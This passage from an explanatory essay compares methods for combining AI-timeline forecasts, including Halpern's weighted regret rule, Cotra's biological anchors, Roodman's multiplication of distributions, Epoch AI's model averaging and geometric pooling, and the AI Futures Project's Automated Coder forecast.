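Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University who also reviewed the report, thought it was the most serious attempt at the question he had seen. He objected mainly to the averaging. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although the forecaster knows far more about the fair one. Similarly, a reader who sees only an average of 8% for AGI by 2036 can't tell whether the models all give 8% or range from zero to about 17%, as Davidson's do.

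Halpern had already developed an alternative. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a delivery robot that has dropped 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten. Under the payoffs they assign, the robot should open the box and count if the two possibilities are equally likely. It should carry on without looking if the probability of one broken cupcake is 51%, and turn back without looking if the probability of ten is 51%. A designer who enters 50% only for lack of information therefore makes the robot open the box almost by accident.

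Their method keeps the models separate:

1. Give each model a weight and update it as in BMA, but rescale so that the largest weight is 1. The models with N = 100 and N = 1,000 would now have weights of 0.65 and 1.
2. For each action and each outcome, calculate the regret, which is how much worse the action does than the best available one would have done.
3. Average each action's regret under each model's probabilities, and multiply by that model's weight.
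4. Choose the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

In symbols, with weights αₖ and utility u(a, s) for action a in outcome s, the rule minimises

maxₖ αₖ Σₛ pₖ(s) [max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

In his reply to Halpern, Davidson illustrated the difference with the decision whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing pays 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing pays 1 either way. Of five equally weighted models, one assigns probability 1 to AGI being near and four assign it 0. The expected payoff is 0.6 from investing and 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected payoff doesn't invest. But the largest regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so Halpern's rule favours investing. It would favour not investing if evidence cut the weight of the "near" model to less than half that of each of the others.

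The regret rule gives the same answer with four "far" models or four hundred, so duplicate models don't distort it as they distort BMA. However, a single extreme model can determine the decision if its weight is high enough, and the rule doesn't supply the prior weights.

The choice can also depend on options that nobody takes, because regret is relative to the best action available. Suppose Davidson's example had a third option that yields 3 if AGI is far and 0 if it is near. The largest regret would then be 3 for investing, 3 for the new option and 2 for not investing. Adding the third option would therefore change the choice from investing to not investing, even though the third option itself is not chosen. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that the choice depends on which options are available.

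They also show that, given many observations from a stable source, the weights converge on the model closest to the truth, and the rule comes to agree with maximising expected utility. The weights converge little when the only observations are that a single event hasn't happened. However long AGI takes, the relative weight of the N = 100 model can't fall below 0.099.

Davidson agreed that combining the models into one probability is a substantive choice, and that it suits people who maximise expected utility but not those who use some other decision rules. He had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and comparing decision rules would have required him to specify the possible actions and their value for each date when AGI might arrive. That is a reasonable defence of the average as a first step, but a forecaster who publishes an average should also publish each model's forecast and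 weight, so that readers with a different decision rule can use them.

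## How to set weights by judgment and combine the forecasts

Like Davidson, Ajeya Cotra chose her weights by judgment. In her report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation training it would take, so she estimated the amount from six biological anchors.

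| Anchor | What determines the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, learning from episodes of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A system with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with episodes of hours or days | 30% |
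| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with episodes of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | 10% |

The typical requirement ranges from about 10²⁷ operations for the lifetime anchor to 10⁴¹ for the evolution anchor. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra used it as an example of a very large training run.

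Cotra combined the anchors in four steps:

1. For each anchor, she estimated a probability distribution for the computation needed with the methods of 2020.
2. She cut the probability of amounts that developers could already afford, because someone would probably have built TAI if so little were enough. She ruled out anything below 10²³ operations and made smaller and smaller cuts up to 10²⁷.
3. She multiplied each distribution by its anchor's weight and added them up.
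4. She compared the total with a forecast of the computation a developer could afford each year.

In symbols, if Aₜ is the affordable computation in year t, and Fₖ(Aₜ) is the chance that it is enough if anchor k is right, then

P(TAI is affordable by year t) = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(Aₜ)

Her best guess was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her figures for 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with best-guess inputs and 45% with aggressive inputs.

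Step 2 is a rough Bayesian update. It removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and under 5% of the others'. The share that remains is the anchor's marginal likelihood, so the evidence lowers the lifetime anchor's weight by a factor of about 1.4 relative to an anchor that lost nothing. (Cotra calls it almost a factor of two.) A factor of 1.4 would lower a prior weight of 7% to about 5%. But Cotra chose the final 5% directly, with the update in mind, and didn't calculate the weights this way.

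### Averaging or multiplying

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to averaging the anchors. He argued that they are all uncertain measurements of the same quantity, and that a Bayesian would combine them by multiplying their distributions point by point and rescaling the result.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose one forecast is a normal distribution centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and another is centred on 2065 with a standard deviation of 10. Multiplying them gives another normal distribution, with

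mean = (2035/25 + 2065/100) / (1/25 + 1/100) = 2041

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/25 + 1/100) = 4.5

Averaging the forecast distributions with equal weights gives a mean of 2050, a standard deviation of 17 years, and a 47% chance of a date after 2050. Multiplying the distributions instead reduces that chance to 2%.

The multiplied forecast is narrower than either original, however much the two disagree. If the later forecast were centred on 2165, the multiplied forecast would be centred on 2061, still with a standard deviation of 4.5, although both originals give 2061 a very low probability. Roodman noticed this oddity himself and described the result as the least unlikely estimate.

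Multiplying distributions is right for two thermometers in the same room if their errors are independent. Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about the least computation that would be enough, and the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors can't both be right, so averaging is correct for her question. Averaging is also safer when forecasts conflict badly. Two sound, independent measurements with the standard deviations above would differ by at least 30 years less than 1% of the time, so a gap that large suggests at least one is wrong.

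Roodman argued more broadly that forecasters should try to explain why their frameworks disagree. He preferred a single framework with two levels of training. One level covers the training of a single system or the life of a single animal, and the other covers the search by researchers or evolution for good designs. If such a framework worked, forecasters would have to guess fewer weights.

Neither operation suits forecasts of separate routes to the same milestone when any one route would be enough, because the first route to succeed determines the date. If the two forecasts above described independent routes, the median date for the first success would be 2035.

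### An error that all the anchors shared

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from early 2026, compares her inputs with later data. She was fairly close on spending and on the price of computation. But effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold her inputs implied. Algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she expected, which explains roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. At the actual rate, effective computation grows by twelve orders of magnitude in 12 years instead of 22.

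Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, then assumed that progress towards TAI would be slower. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

All the anchors used the same forecasts of prices and spending. Their rates of algorithmic progress differed, but Cotra based them all on the same evidence, and all were too slow. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, while a threefold yearly gain halves it in under eight months. Averaging over the anchors couldn't correct this error because they all shared it. Putting more weight on the anchors that required the least computation would have made the median earlier, but the rates would still have been wrong.

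The anchors drew much of the criticism but mattered less. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

One remedy is to average over growth rates as well as anchors. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, pointed out that Cotra had entered the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as single numbers when they should have been distributions. His median was 2036 with a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years for algorithms, a smaller network and different weights. A more aggressive version gave 2032. He changed the weights and the other inputs together, so these results don't show how much each change contributed.

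Changing several inputs at once can also make a model look more stable than it is, because their effects can offset each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) tried very different weights along with four other changes, and the median moved only from 2052 to 2065. Faster algorithmic progress made the date earlier, while lower spending, slower economic growth and a slower fall in prices made it later. A forecaster who wants to know which inputs matter should first change them one at a time.

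### Averaging five models

Epoch AI later averaged whole models in a review of forecasts available around 2022. Eight staff members judged how likely each of five models was to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers so they added up to one, then averaged the results. The table also gives the weights of the two respondents who differed most.

| Model | Chance of TAI or AGI by 2100 | Average weight | Respondent 5 | Respondent 3 |
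|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's anchors | 78% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Davidson's models | 20% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 21% | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Rate of major AI discoveries | 15% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Simulation of a whole human brain | 88% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 51% | 33% | 69% |

The two respondents weighted the same five forecasts, but one's weights imply a 33% chance by 2100 and the other's imply 69%. The other six respondents' weights imply between 44% and 65%. (Epoch AI's published average is 54%, probably because it fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging.) The combined median was 2089, which isn't near any model's median. Two models had medians of 2052 and 2064, and the other three had medians after 2100.

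Epoch AI justified the linear average by the law of total probability, treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold. That works when only one model can be right, but some of these models are compatible. Davidson deliberately left out evidence that Cotra used, so both models could be sound given the evidence they include. The average makes more sense as a way for a forecaster who doubts Cotra's framework to hedge by giving some weight to one that assumes less.

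Scaling the weights to add up to one also removes the chance that every model is wrong. Someone who gave each of five models a 10% chance of being accurate would end up with five weights of 20%, and the 50% chance that all five are wrong would disappear from the forecast.

### Pooling people's overall forecasts

The review also covered forecasts that people had made by judgment, using whatever evidence they thought relevant. Epoch AI combined these with the geometric mean of odds, which it considered best practice for pooling experts' information. If person i gives a probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the combined odds are

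Πᵢ [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]^wᵢ

For two equally weighted forecasts of 1% and 50%, the odds are 1/99 and 1. Their geometric mean is about 0.10, which is a probability of 9%. The linear average of the two probabilities is 25.5%.

One argument for this rule is that forecasters can update on shared evidence before or after pooling and get the same result. If everyone learns something that doubles the odds, the combined odds also double. A linear average has this property only if the weights change too, as they do in BMA. Because the exponents add up to one, copying a forecast and splitting its weight between the copies also leaves the result unchanged, whereas Roodman's multiplication would make the forecast more confident.

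The geometric rule suits rival models less well, because a single forecast of zero makes the combined probability zero. Davidson's 10% weight on AGI being impossible lowers the forecast by about a tenth in a linear average, but would reduce it to zero under the geometric rule.

The people's combined median was 2045, 44 years earlier than the models', mainly because the people expected TAI sooner than most of the models predicted. The choice of combination rule explains little of the difference. The two rules give results within five percentage points of each other for both groups when applied to the published probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

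The five forecasts also overlapped, so the pool contains less information than five independent forecasts would. The largest weight, 0.40, went to Samotsvety, a team selected partly for its results on the forecasting site Metaculus, and Metaculus's own forecast had a weight of 0.23. Cotra's personal forecast, with a weight of 0.17, came from an updated version of her anchors model.

### Three methods that agree

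In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its forecast of an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

The group's model projects the growth of effective computation and needs an estimate of how much an Automated Coder requires. The authors used three anchors for that estimate:

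- **Time horizon** is the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.
- **Coding uplift** is how many times faster software engineers work with AI.
- **Revenue** is the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer.

Each author weighted the three resulting forecasts, and the model mixed them. Uplift got the most weight because the authors found it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would produce than what time horizon or revenue would correspond to one.

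A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling engineers' speed, that an Automated Coder would multiply it by 20, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and points to spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give almost four years.

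All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to make his own forecast slightly more confident than the model's. The agreement is some evidence about the computation required, because three different measures could easily have implied very different amounts. It is much weaker evidence about the date, because all three methods use the same projection of computing power and of AI's contribution to AI research, and the same people chose their inputs. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased, and Eli Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

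Suppose three methods each give a date whose error has a standard deviation of 3 years, and 80% of the variance comes from inputs that all three share. Even if agreement among the dates showed that the errors from unshared inputs were zero, the standard deviation would fall only to 2.7 years. If the errors were fully independent, averaging the three dates would reduce it to 1.7 years.

A mixture already accounts for agreement between the forecasts, because the between-model variance is zero when they coincide. Narrowing the mixture further is a partial version of Roodman's multiplication and requires the same assumption of independent errors.

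Cotra's anchors also seemed to agree. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022 that four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, and asked whether that meant anything. Much of the agreement came from the growth forecast that the anchors shared, which was wrong. At the forecast rate of 3.6-fold growth a year, a millionfold difference in the computation required changes the date by only 11 years.

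### Allowing for what the models omit

Brendan Halstead, another author of the AI Futures Project update, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Some of the factors he listed as missing from the model pointed to an earlier date, such as signs that AI was already good at choosing research directions. Others pointed to a later date, including the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AI would hold back automation, and problems nobody had thought of.

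His adjustment is equivalent to adding another model to the mixture. For example, an unspecified model with 20% of the weight would produce the new figures if it gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Its weight has to be at least 14%, because even a model that gave no chance by 2030 would need that much weight to lower the combined forecast from 70% to 60%. Stating the adjustment this way shows readers how much the forecaster trusts the listed models and lets them substitute their own figure.

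Lifland also moved his forecast later, partly because of his experience with an earlier model. That model had given a median of December 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, and he had chosen 2030 instead. By mid-2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This only weakly supports the adjustment, because the milestone hadn't arrived, so nobody could score either date.

The direction of an allowance matters as well as its size. Cotra reserved 10% for requirements above all her anchors and assumed that TAI wouldn't arrive this century in that case. On that assumption, raising the allowance to 25%, which she considered defensible, would have cut her forecast for 2100 from 78% to 65%. It would also have moved her median later, even though she had actually erred by expecting slower progress than occurred. She had no similar allowance for progress much faster than her inputs implied.
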